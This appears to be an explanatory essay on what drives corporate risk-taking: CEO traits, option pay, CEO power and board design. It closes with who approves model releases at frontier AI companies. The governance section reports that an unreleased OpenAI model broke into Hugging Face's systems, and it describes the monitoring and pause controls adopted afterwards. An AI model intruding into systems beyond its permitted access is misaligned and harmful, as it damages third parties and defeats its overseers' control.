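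Real outcomes are correlated, so false results tend to occur together. Debt raises share-price volatility, so a trait that happens to go with high leverage in one sample will often go with high volatility too. The expected number of false results is still five, but they are more persuasive because they look like a consistent pattern.

Researchers also choose how to run each test. Kamiya and colleagues measured facial width as a ratio, as a rank, and by whether a CEO's face was in the widest half, third or tenth. They measured volatility over one, two and three years. They presented these alternatives mostly as checks on their main results, which is good practice. But for the premiums that CEOs paid in acquisitions, they showed results for the widest tenth of faces and noted that other versions gave less statistically significant results.

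Dividing the sample into subgroups adds more tests. *A Face Only an Investor Could Love*, an early study of the subject, found that firms whose male CEOs had wider faces performed better financially, especially where the leadership team was "cognitively simple". Researchers could also have found an explanation for a stronger result in complex teams.

The theory about faces can fit almost any result. Published studies link wide faces to both misreported accounts and charitable giving. *The Influence of Managerial Risk-Taking and Corporate Leadership on Firm Sustainability* found that environmental and social ratings were half a point lower on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of CEO face width. Yet ratings rose when a wider-faced CEO took over, and the study suggests that sustainability may need some calculated risk-taking.

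Selective publication fills the literature with these chance findings. If 10 of 100 possible links between traits and risk are real, and a study has a 50% chance of detecting a real one, researchers will find about five real links and, at the usual 5% significance threshold, four or five false ones. If journals publish only significant results, nearly half of the published findings will be wrong. If researchers can also try three quite different versions of each analysis, about 13 of the 90 false links will appear significant, and false findings will outnumber real ones.

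One remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. With 100 tests, requiring a p-value below 0.0005 (the 5% threshold divided by 100) keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%.

| Result | p-value | Below 0.0005? |
|---|---|---|
| CEO's mortgage and firm's leverage (Cronqvist and colleagues) | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Pilot's licence and volatility (Cain and McKeon) | 0.002 | No |
| Pilot's licence and leverage (Cain and McKeon) | 0.044 | No |
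| Pilot's licence and acquisitions (Cain and McKeon) | 0.038 | No |
| Woman replacing a man and leverage (Faccio and colleagues) | below 0.0005 | Yes |
| Facial width and volatility (Kamiya and colleagues) | 0.002 | No |
| Facial width and leverage (Kamiya and colleagues) | 0.003 | No |
| Facial width and acquisitions (Kamiya and colleagues) | 0.00003 | Yes |

The threshold is strict, and a real effect can easily miss it in a sample with only 179 pilots. A result that passes is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect selection or a badly specified model. Facial width passes for acquisitions, although the proposed mechanism has little support. Flying has a much more plausible connection to risk but fails on all three outcomes.

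Statistically significant results can also mislead when they rest on very few people. Cronqvist and colleagues tested traits from earlier studies on their own sample and found that growing up in the Depression was significantly related to lower company debt. But only about two of the CEOs in the sample were old enough to have grown up then, and the researchers warn readers not to rely on the result.

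Repeating a study on new data is a better remedy than a stricter threshold. In the example with 10 real links, a second study of each published finding would confirm two or three of the five real ones, but only about one in 40 of the false ones would reach significance again in the same direction. About 4% of the confirmed findings would be false, compared with nearly half of the published ones. The second study has to use different firms or years, or it will pick up the same chance patterns. *CEO facial width predicts firm financial policies* also found higher leverage under wider-faced CEOs, but if it covers many of the same large companies, it adds much less evidence than a new sample would. Cronqvist and colleagues note that most studies of CEOs and debt examine different traits, and that the few that examine the same trait do not always agree.

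## Pay, power and boards

A board can rewrite a CEO's pay contract, divide the CEO's authority and appoint directors who will object to a bad plan, but it can't change the CEO's childhood or temperament. These arrangements are easier to study than traits in one respect. Accounting rules, laws and pay plans change on known dates, often for reasons unrelated to a particular firm, so researchers can compare what the same CEO does before and after the change.

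### Why options reward volatility

Suppose a CEO has an option to buy a share for $100, today's price. If the share is equally likely to end at $110 or $90, the option pays $10 or nothing, an average of $5. If a riskier strategy changes the two outcomes to $140 and $60, the option pays $40 or nothing, an average of $20. Shareholders average $100 a share either way, but the riskier strategy makes the option worth four times as much. Economists call this property convexity. They measure it with vega, the dollar gain in the value of a CEO's holdings when the share's volatility rises by one percentage point.

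Options can also make a cautious CEO avoid risk, because they tie more of the CEO's wealth to the share price. Suppose the CEO has an option to buy a share at $100, and the share has risen to $200. If the price then rises or falls by $40, the option pays $140 or $60. If it rises or falls by $80, the option pays $180 or $20. The average is $100 in both cases, so the CEO bears more risk without a higher average payoff. Delta, the CEO's dollar gain when the share price rises by 1%, measures how closely the CEO's wealth is tied to the share price. An ordinary grant of options raises both vega and delta, so it could increase or reduce risk-taking.

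### Larger and smaller option grants

A board may grant more options when it already wants more risk, so comparing firms that grant many options with firms that grant few doesn't show how options affect risk-taking. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem by studying pay plans that fix a CEO's option grants for several years. Their data cover CEOs of S&P 1500 firms from 1992 to 2010.

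Under a fixed-value plan, a CEO receives options worth the same amount each year, usually for two years, and the amount then tends to jump. The value of new options rose about 15% more in the first year of a new plan than in other years. There is no obvious reason for a firm to need to take more risk just when a pay plan expires. Because some CEOs renegotiate early, Shue and Townsend used the length of each plan to predict when the next would start.

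Their second test used fixed-number plans, which give a CEO the same number of options every year. If the share price rises from $100 to $120, a CEO on such a plan gets options worth $1.2 million instead of $1 million. A CEO on a fixed-value plan gets fewer options, still worth $1 million. So when a whole industry's shares rise, a CEO on a fixed-number plan receives a larger grant for reasons that have little to do with the firm's own business plans.

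Both tests gave similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised share-price volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%, and extra borrowing accounted for nearly half of the increase. The effects on investment were too imprecise to interpret. Volatility did not rise significantly when a new plan was due but the grant didn't grow, which makes it less likely that some other regular cycle within the firm caused the increase.

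These results are better evidence of causation than almost anything in the research on traits, because a CEO's fixed temperament cannot explain why risk rises in one year and not the next. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. In 2000, the median CEO on a fixed-value plan received new options worth about $1.2 million, while the median value of options already held was about $4.6 million. A 10% larger grant would therefore add only about 2% to the total value of a CEO's options, yet the estimated increase in volatility is nearly 4%. Shue and Townsend also note that volatility and leverage at large public firms stayed roughly stable while option pay grew a great deal. They present their estimates as a guide to the effects of moderate changes in pay.

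A large cut in option pay had much less effect. Until a new accounting rule, FAS 123R, took effect in 2005, American firms could grant options at the market price without reporting any expense. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, estimated that options then fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of CEO pay, with the largest cuts at firms that faced the largest accounting charges. They found little evidence that financial policies, investment or share prices became less risky.

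This conflicts with Shue and Townsend's estimate. If options fell from 40% to 23% of a CEO's pay and total pay stayed the same, the value of the options would fall by more than 40%. Based on Shue and Townsend's figures, volatility would then fall by roughly 15% to 23%.

Part of the explanation is that boards replaced the options they cut with bonuses, restricted stock and long-term awards. Shue and Townsend point out that by 2008 nearly 40% of share awards depended on performance. Like an option, such an award pays nothing below a threshold and more above it. The rule also applied to all firms at about the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. In addition, more than 100 firms had begun to report options as an expense as early as 2002.

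Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2016), in *The causal effect of option pay on corporate risk management*, studied the same accounting change with a comparison group. They measured how much oil and gas producers hedged, or used contracts to protect themselves against price changes. After the rule, firms that had paid their CEOs in options increased their hedging sharply compared with similar firms that had not used options or had already reported them as an expense. The result may not apply to other industries, because an oil producer can hedge more within weeks, while a manufacturer may need years to change its business. But it suggests that the earlier null result came partly from the lack of a comparison group.

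### When a firm suddenly becomes riskier

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, studied how boards and CEOs react when the US government adds a chemical to its list of known carcinogens after firms have exposed their workers to it. The firms then face possible lawsuits and costly regulation. Gormley and colleagues compared 143 firms in affected industries with 341 others. After a listing, the variance of the affected firms' share returns (the square of their volatility) rose by about 60%.

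Boards soon reduced both the vega and the delta of new pay. These CEOs also exercised about $2 million more in options than other CEOs in the year of the listing. But three years later, options and shares from before the listing still accounted for almost half of their total vega.

This delay let researchers compare how CEOs with different incentives responded to the same kind of shock. Variance rose about 50% more when the CEO's vega before the listing was one standard deviation higher. CEOs with higher vega reduced debt and R&D less, built up less cash, and were 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy a company in an unrelated business. A higher delta was associated with the opposite pattern for debt and cash, which is consistent with exposure to the share price making CEOs cautious.

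The new danger was unexpected, but the CEOs' existing pay was not randomly assigned. Bold CEOs may prefer contracts with many options, in which case vega is partly a proxy for boldness. Gormley and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule this out. They reply that boards should give more options to cautious CEOs, who need the encouragement, but that isn't evidence that boards did so.

The studies are compatible if options increase risk-taking but replacing them with other performance pay reduces it only slightly. Their estimates of the effect's size still differ, and Shue and Townsend's is unlikely to hold for large changes in pay.

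Options may also affect large losses more than large gains. *Swinging for the fences* (Sanders and Hambrick, 2007) found that CEOs with many options invested more and produced more extreme results in both directions, with more big losses than big gains. Its design doesn't rule out selection as well as Shue and Townsend's does, but it examines extreme gains and losses, which ordinary volatility measures capture poorly.

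### Power and extreme results

Pay affects what a CEO wants to do, and power affects whether anyone can stop it. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, define a powerful CEO as one who can consistently influence key decisions despite potential opposition from other executives. They used three signs of power:

- the CEO founded the company;
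- the CEO is the only executive on the board;
- the CEO is both chair and president, or is chair of a firm with no president or chief operating officer.

Their theory does not require powerful CEOs to like risk. It builds on work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who showed that groups can reduce the effect of individual mistakes.

Suppose half of a firm's possible projects would gain $10 million each and half would lose $10 million each. Each executive approves 70% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones. The table compares a CEO who decides alone with two executives who judge independently and must both approve a project.

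| | CEO alone | Two who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good projects approved | 70% | 49% |
| Share of bad projects approved | 30% | 9% |
| Average gain per project considered | $2 million | $2 million |
| Standard deviation | $6.8 million | $5.0 million |
| Share of all projects that lose money | 15% | 4.5% |

The second executive blocks many bad projects but also many good ones. In this example the two effects cancel out, so power changes the spread of results without changing the average. With other numbers, the average could rise or fall.

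Adams and colleagues tested the theory on 336 firms from the 1998 Fortune 500, excluding banks and utilities, with data from 1992 to 1999. They ranked the firms by the three signs of CEO power combined. Average monthly returns, after allowing for the market, varied twice as much among firms with the most powerful fifth of CEOs as among those with the least powerful fifth (standard deviations of 1.4% and 0.7%). The firms with powerful CEOs included both the best and the worst performers, and the researchers found no evidence that they did worse on average.

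Firms' returns also varied about 22% more from month to month when the CEO was a founder, after controlling for industry, firm size, firm age, debt and the CEO's shareholding. The other two signs of power had positive but insignificant effects in this test. All three mattered for the variability of return on assets, with increases of 26% to 40% relative to the average.

In industries where experts judged that managers had little freedom, the three signs of power had virtually no relation to how much share returns varied. In industries with more freedom, all three were associated with more variable returns. This is consistent with the idea that power matters because it lets CEOs act on their own judgement. However, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, the experts may have judged that managers in some industries had more freedom because those industries were already volatile.

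### Reverse causation and the case of founders

Volatile returns could also make a CEO more powerful. A CEO who has had several excellent years can demand more authority, and a firm in trouble may give one person control so that it can act quickly. Adams and colleagues therefore checked which came first. When a CEO became the only executive on the board, very high or very low returns became more likely over the next two years. Extreme returns did not make a CEO more likely to become the only executive on the board later, and may have made it slightly less likely.

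This is useful evidence about one sign of power, but it doesn't help much with founders, for whom the main result is strongest. Founder status changed in only about 1% of annual observations, too few to establish the order of events. Adams and colleagues instead predicted whether a founder would be in charge from the number of founders and whether they had died before 1992. This raised the estimated effect on monthly volatility from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Average volatility was 9.4%, so the new estimate implies that having a founder as CEO nearly doubles it.

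That is implausibly large. A firm whose founder died before 1992 is usually an old one, and a firm with several founders may be in a different kind of industry from a firm with one. The study controls for age and industry, but perhaps not well enough to remove these differences.

Founders differ from other CEOs in more than power. They probably have a greater taste for risk than people who rise through established companies, and many build the firm around a single product. The founder result could therefore be due to power, personality or the type of company. Board composition is a better measure of power alone, but it is more weakly related to volatility.

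The finding that powerful CEOs did no worse on average needs similar caution. The only founders in the sample are those who built one of the largest companies in America, so founders whose gambles failed earlier are missing. This probably makes founders look better than they are. Adams and colleagues rightly argue that the missing failures should make greater variability harder to find, but the same gap means the study can't show whether giving founders control is harmless on average.

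Power might also change executives' traits. *CEO Power And Risk-Taking*, a conceptual paper, argues that power can produce overconfidence and strengthen narcissism. If so, researchers who control for power may remove part of the trait effect they are trying to estimate.

Powerful CEOs may also put their firms at risk without making bold decisions. The Irish Times' *Beware of powerful CEOs* describes a study that found a greater risk of a share-price crash at companies with powerful CEOs, who were more likely to hold back bad news. If a firm hides its problems, its share price may be unusually steady until those problems become public, so low volatility is poor evidence that a powerful CEO is running a safe company.

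### Compared with the effects of traits

The table gives several results as a percentage of typical share-price volatility, so readers can compare the effects of pay and power with those of the traits covered in earlier sections.

| Difference | Change in volatility | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CEO is a founder | +22% | Different firms |
| CEO is the only executive on the board | +7%, not significant | Different firms |
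| New option grant is 10% larger | +2.8% to +4.2% | The same CEO in different years |
| CEO had moderate childhood exposure to disasters, compared with none | +10% | Different CEOs of the same firm |
| CEO has a pilot's licence | +6% to +9% | Different firms, or different CEOs of the same firm |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a 25% larger option grant would raise volatility about as much as replacing an ordinary CEO with one who is a pilot. The option study has the best design, although the size of its estimated effect is doubtful. The founder effect is the largest, but it reflects other differences as well as power. So the evidence that pay and power matter is at least as good as the evidence for most traits, but it doesn't show that traits are unimportant.

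### Overconfident CEOs under closer oversight

The most direct way to test whether rules can restrain a trait is to change the rules while the trait stays the same. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the stock-exchange listing rules that came with it as such a change. Congress passed the law after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The exchanges required most listed firms to have a majority of independent directors, and individual firms did not choose the timing of either change.

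The method compares the change in investment at overconfident CEOs' firms with the change at other firms. Suppose overconfident CEOs' firms invested 12% of their assets a year before the law and 9% afterwards, while other firms invested 9% and then 8%. Both groups cut investment, perhaps because the economy had weakened, but the gap between them narrowed from three points to one. That two-point narrowing is the estimated effect of the law on overconfident CEOs.

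In a 2014 working paper, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, the same researchers report that overconfident CEOs reduced investment and exposure to risk after the law and paid higher dividends. They also made better acquisitions, and their firms had better operating performance and higher market values. Overconfidence is usually identified by late exercise of options, which may also reflect a taste for risk. That ambiguity matters less here, because either way the same kind of CEO behaved differently once the rules changed.

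The result also helps with the problem of selection. If these firms were risky for reasons other than overconfidence, it isn't clear why a law about oversight would weaken the link between overconfidence and risk. The change should be concentrated in firms whose boards did not already meet the new standard if independent directors were responsible for it.

The timing allows other explanations, though. Technology shares had collapsed between 2000 and 2002, and CEOs who had invested most during the boom had the most to cut. Some firms also began to report options as an expense in 2002, so pay was changing at the same time as oversight. Sarbanes-Oxley itself required CEOs to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. An overconfident CEO may have become more careful because of those penalties rather than because directors objected.

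A companion study, *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, gives some support to the role of legal consequences. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that shareholders were more likely to sue overconfident executives. Better governance reduced the risk of a lawsuit, including after Sarbanes-Oxley, and overconfident CEOs appeared to moderate their behaviour after being sued.

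In *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, Goel and Thakor present a model in which a board acting in shareholders' interests is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one. In the model, some overconfidence raises the firm's value because it offsets a risk-averse CEO's caution, but too much reduces it. The board therefore dismisses CEOs who are either extremely overconfident or extremely lacking in confidence.

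Competition for promotion may favor risk-takers even when the board doesn't intend it to. Suppose ten division heads have equal ability, and the board promotes whoever has the best results. If one takes gambles that make their results twice as variable as the others', their chance of promotion is almost one in four instead of one in ten. If that person became CEO, the board would have to control the habit of gambling that helped them get the job.

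Weaker oversight does not always lead to more risk. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Low, who found that firms whose CEOs had little reward for volatility in their pay became less volatile after a court ruling protected the firms from takeovers. A cautious CEO with a secure job may avoid difficult decisions. Closer oversight could therefore make an overconfident CEO take less risk and a cautious one take more, and a study that averaged the two might find no effect.

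### Board size

If groups reduce individual errors, larger boards should make firms steadier. Testing this is difficult because firms choose their boards. *The effect of misalignment of CEO risk tolerance and corporate governance structures* cites research showing that boards become larger and more independent as firms grow and diversify. Adams and colleagues found that large, diversified firms had less volatile shares. A simple comparison of firms would therefore link large boards to low risk even if board size had no effect on risk.

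Boards also vary with the CEO's personality. The misalignment study covered more than 8,000 annual observations of large US firms and estimated CEOs' risk tolerance using software that infers personality from the words they speak. CEOs who also chaired boards with more independent directors were less tolerant of risk. Firms whose governance did not fit their CEO's risk tolerance, by the study's measure, had lower returns on assets and equity. Because boards vary with the CEO's personality, it is hard to tell whether the board or the CEO is responsible for the firm's risk.

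There is also a mathematical reason to expect only a small effect from adding directors to a board that is already large. If *n* people have equal influence and the group adopts the average of their opinions, its typical error is:

*group's error = one person's error × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)*

If the correlation between decision-makers' errors, *r*, is 0.3, adding a second person to a single decision-maker reduces the typical error by 19%. Expanding a board from eight directors to twelve reduces it by only about 4%. If all the directors rely on the CEO for information, *r* will be higher and additional directors will help even less.

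This fits Adams and colleagues' finding that share returns were less variable when at least one other executive sat on the board. That person knows the business well enough to disagree with the CEO. But they found no relation between variability and whether the CEO helped select directors, which might be expected to matter if it produced a like-minded board. They suggest that CEOs may influence nominations even without a formal role, or that boards leave most decisions to the top executives.

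### Whether groups are more cautious than individuals

The calculation assumes that a group settles on the average of its members' opinions. Some early experiments supported this. Adams and colleagues cite Kogan and Wallach, who found in 1966 that a group's judgement was the average of its members' earlier judgements, even after discussion.

But other experiments found that groups chose more risk than their members had favoured individually, a pattern psychologists called the risky shift. Suppose five directors would approve a project only if its chance of success were at least 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% respectively. If they compromised, they would require 60% as a group. After a risky shift, they might accept 50%.

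Later research described a broader pattern, group polarisation, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already favoured. Fairly bold groups become bolder, and fairly cautious ones may become more cautious. Members hear more arguments for the side they already prefer, and those who want the group's approval have a reason to agree. A related idea is groupthink, in which the desire for agreement stops members from raising objections.

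Polarisation can cancel out the benefit of averaging. With four people and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, averaging reduces the typical error by 31%. If discussion then moved each group about 45% further from neutral, the error would be as large as one person's alone. Boards discussed risk more positively under narcissistic CEOs, which suggests that this could happen in practice, although those boards may simply have had better projects.

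Adams and colleagues measure risk by how much a firm's results vary, and they point out that the experiments define it differently. Their study suggests that sharing power makes large companies' results less variable, but much of that evidence comes from the founder effect. The experiments give a reason to doubt that adding people always helps, especially if they think alike.

The rule for reaching a decision can matter more than the number of people deciding. In the earlier example, two executives who had to agree approved 9% of the bad projects. If either executive could approve a project alone, they would approve 91% of the good projects and 51% of the bad ones. The average gain would still be $2 million per project, but more than a quarter of all projects considered would lose money, compared with 15% when the CEO decides alone.

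## Who decides on model releases at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has its own rules for release decisions, which are decisions to put a model into use, inside or outside the company, or to hold it back. The research on power and boards suggests it may matter who can approve a release, who can stop one, and who can remove the person deciding. As of late 2026, the public record on these questions is fullest for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

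### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) treats this as a sign that the bodies overseeing AI companies may have less power than they appear to.

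OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman as CEO, but it couldn't make the removal last without the support of employees and investors. The case is weaker evidence about disputes over a release, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. If the directors had said that Altman was about to release a dangerous model, more employees might have sided with them.

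### The foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the company but, under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, appoints and removes all its directors. If the board refused to dismiss a CEO, the foundation could replace the directors with people who would.

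The foundation might hesitate to overrule the commercial board, because many of its directors also sit on that board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two foundation directors are more detached. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, observes the commercial board without a vote.

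The same memorandum gives the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

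The decision then goes through four stages:

1. Staff report on what the model can do and how well the planned safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.
3. The CEO, or a person the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
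4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's advisory group has no veto. Under the company's framework, leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The CEO or the CEO's delegate appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which OpenAI says will bring in fresh perspectives, but short terms also make it easy to drop an adviser who often objects.

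In the earlier example of executives choosing projects, a CEO deciding alone approved 30% of the bad ones, and two executives who had to agree approved 9%. OpenAI's process falls between the two because the committee can veto a release, but the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. If the committee judges as well as the second executive did but looks closely at only half of the releases, about 20% of the bad ones would get through. The protection depends heavily on whether the committee hears about a problem in time.

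Reversing a release decision would often come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI includes a risk in the framework only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but doing so wouldn't remove a pathogen that somebody had already made with the model's help.

The CEO also has the final say on changes to the framework, which go through the same process. One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders can check the last two conditions fairly easily, but the first depends on OpenAI's own assessment.

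### Whether the changes of 2026 moved the decision

OpenAI issued several new safety documents in 2026, but none appears to have taken the final release decision away from the CEO. In May it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. The document refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of who decides on deployment. It also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary a role in overseeing risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the new framework go to the Safety and Security Committee. At the time of publication, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

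In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had Critical capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI decided to delay Astra's release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

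On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training of models intended for release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never paused parts of its development over safety concerns before. OpenAI described the pause as its own decision and did not mention the Safety and Security Committee.

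The written rule seems to have influenced what OpenAI did, but it left the company a lot of freedom. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under new security requirements. This may well have complied with the rule, but OpenAI wrote those requirements after Astra had approached the Critical threshold, and it judged for itself whether they were adequate. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

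Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On September 1, during the rewrite, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain frontier training runs. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

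OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. A day later, Stokel-Walker still described the CEO or a designated alternative as having the final say. A further review could make a careless release less likely, even if the same person makes the final decision.

Staff have more power to stop research than before. Under the rules announced in August, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model seems likely to have broken a critical security boundary. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause. By contrast, the CEO can approve a release despite some remaining risk.

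The quality of a release decision also depends on the people who test the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including those of the head of safety systems and the head of ethics. Such changes could worsen the advice the CEO receives even if the rules stay the same, though it isn't known whether that has happened.

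There is also some evidence of commercial pressure. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face incident, employees had warned OpenAI's managers that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during testing. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the employees said managers told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If that account is right, the schedule was already limiting the evidence that would later reach the advisory group and the CEO.

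### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Like OpenAI's commercial arm, it is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, appoints and removes four of its seven directors. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

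In principle, the trust's appointees can remove Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who is also one of the founders. Suppose the board votes on dismissal by simple majority, and the three directors elected by the founders oppose it. All four of the trust's directors would then have to vote in favour. If one dissented, the trust could replace that director and the board could vote again, but this would take time and be a very public fight.

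The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the selection of five people to oversee such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Researchers know even less about how trustees' traits affect risk than about how CEOs' traits do.

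It is less clear who decides on releases. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the final decision to the CEO and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the details may have changed. The flotation prospectus doesn't make clear who decides, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement in it for management to defer to the board on releases.

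Anthropic's arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's in that trustees who should have no financial stake chose most of its directors, whereas many of OpenAI's foundation directors also sit on the commercial board. It is weaker in that the trust's known powers concern who sits on the board, whereas OpenAI's public agreement with a state official gives a named committee the power to halt a release. To stop a particular release, Anthropic's trust would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which can take much longer than the release itself.

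### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together long held just over half of its votes, because some of their shares carry ten votes each. They can therefore elect the board, which can replace Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, internal councils review and approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. The councils' members work for the company, so senior executives could presumably overrule them.

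Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's CEO and holds most of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then vote them out. The same is broadly true of Elon Musk at xAI, which became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) refers to the AI business as XSI.

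These differences in structure may matter less than they seem to. Lévesque (2026) compared Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a November report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry. The report argues that all three companies ultimately put money before their mission when the two conflict. Frontier models are so expensive that their developers must keep raising funds. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

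The argument fits OpenAI's gradual change from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation. The August pause is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI says its new security requirements added great cost and delay to its research. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prevent another break-in, so the pause doesn't show what the company would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted. Structure may also make little difference in ordinary years but a great deal in a crisis, and a comparison of three companies over a few years could easily miss this.

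### Twelve safety frameworks compared

Legislators increasingly rely on the companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

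The gap between typical and best practice was widest for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, compared with 75% for the best practices combined. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Seven companies also scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is wide because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still new. Low scores on governance are therefore harder to excuse than low scores on risk analysis.

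Most frameworks also left executives wide discretion. They used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, as OpenAI did in its clause on rivals. If each company lowers its safeguards because another has done so, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

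The scores measure what companies have written down, so they would underrate a company with good unwritten habits and overrate one with empty promises. They also depend on the researchers' judgement and choice of criteria. Even a clear rule may not restrain anyone. OpenAI's framework clearly assigns the decision to the CEO or a delegate, but it also lets that person accept whatever risk remains.

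California law now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 12 minutes, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents than the fine. European law goes further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market.

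### The White House accord

The US federal government has mostly left oversight to the companies. On September 29, 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump also signed. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that the White House called "morally binding". According to Görgen, it encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor.

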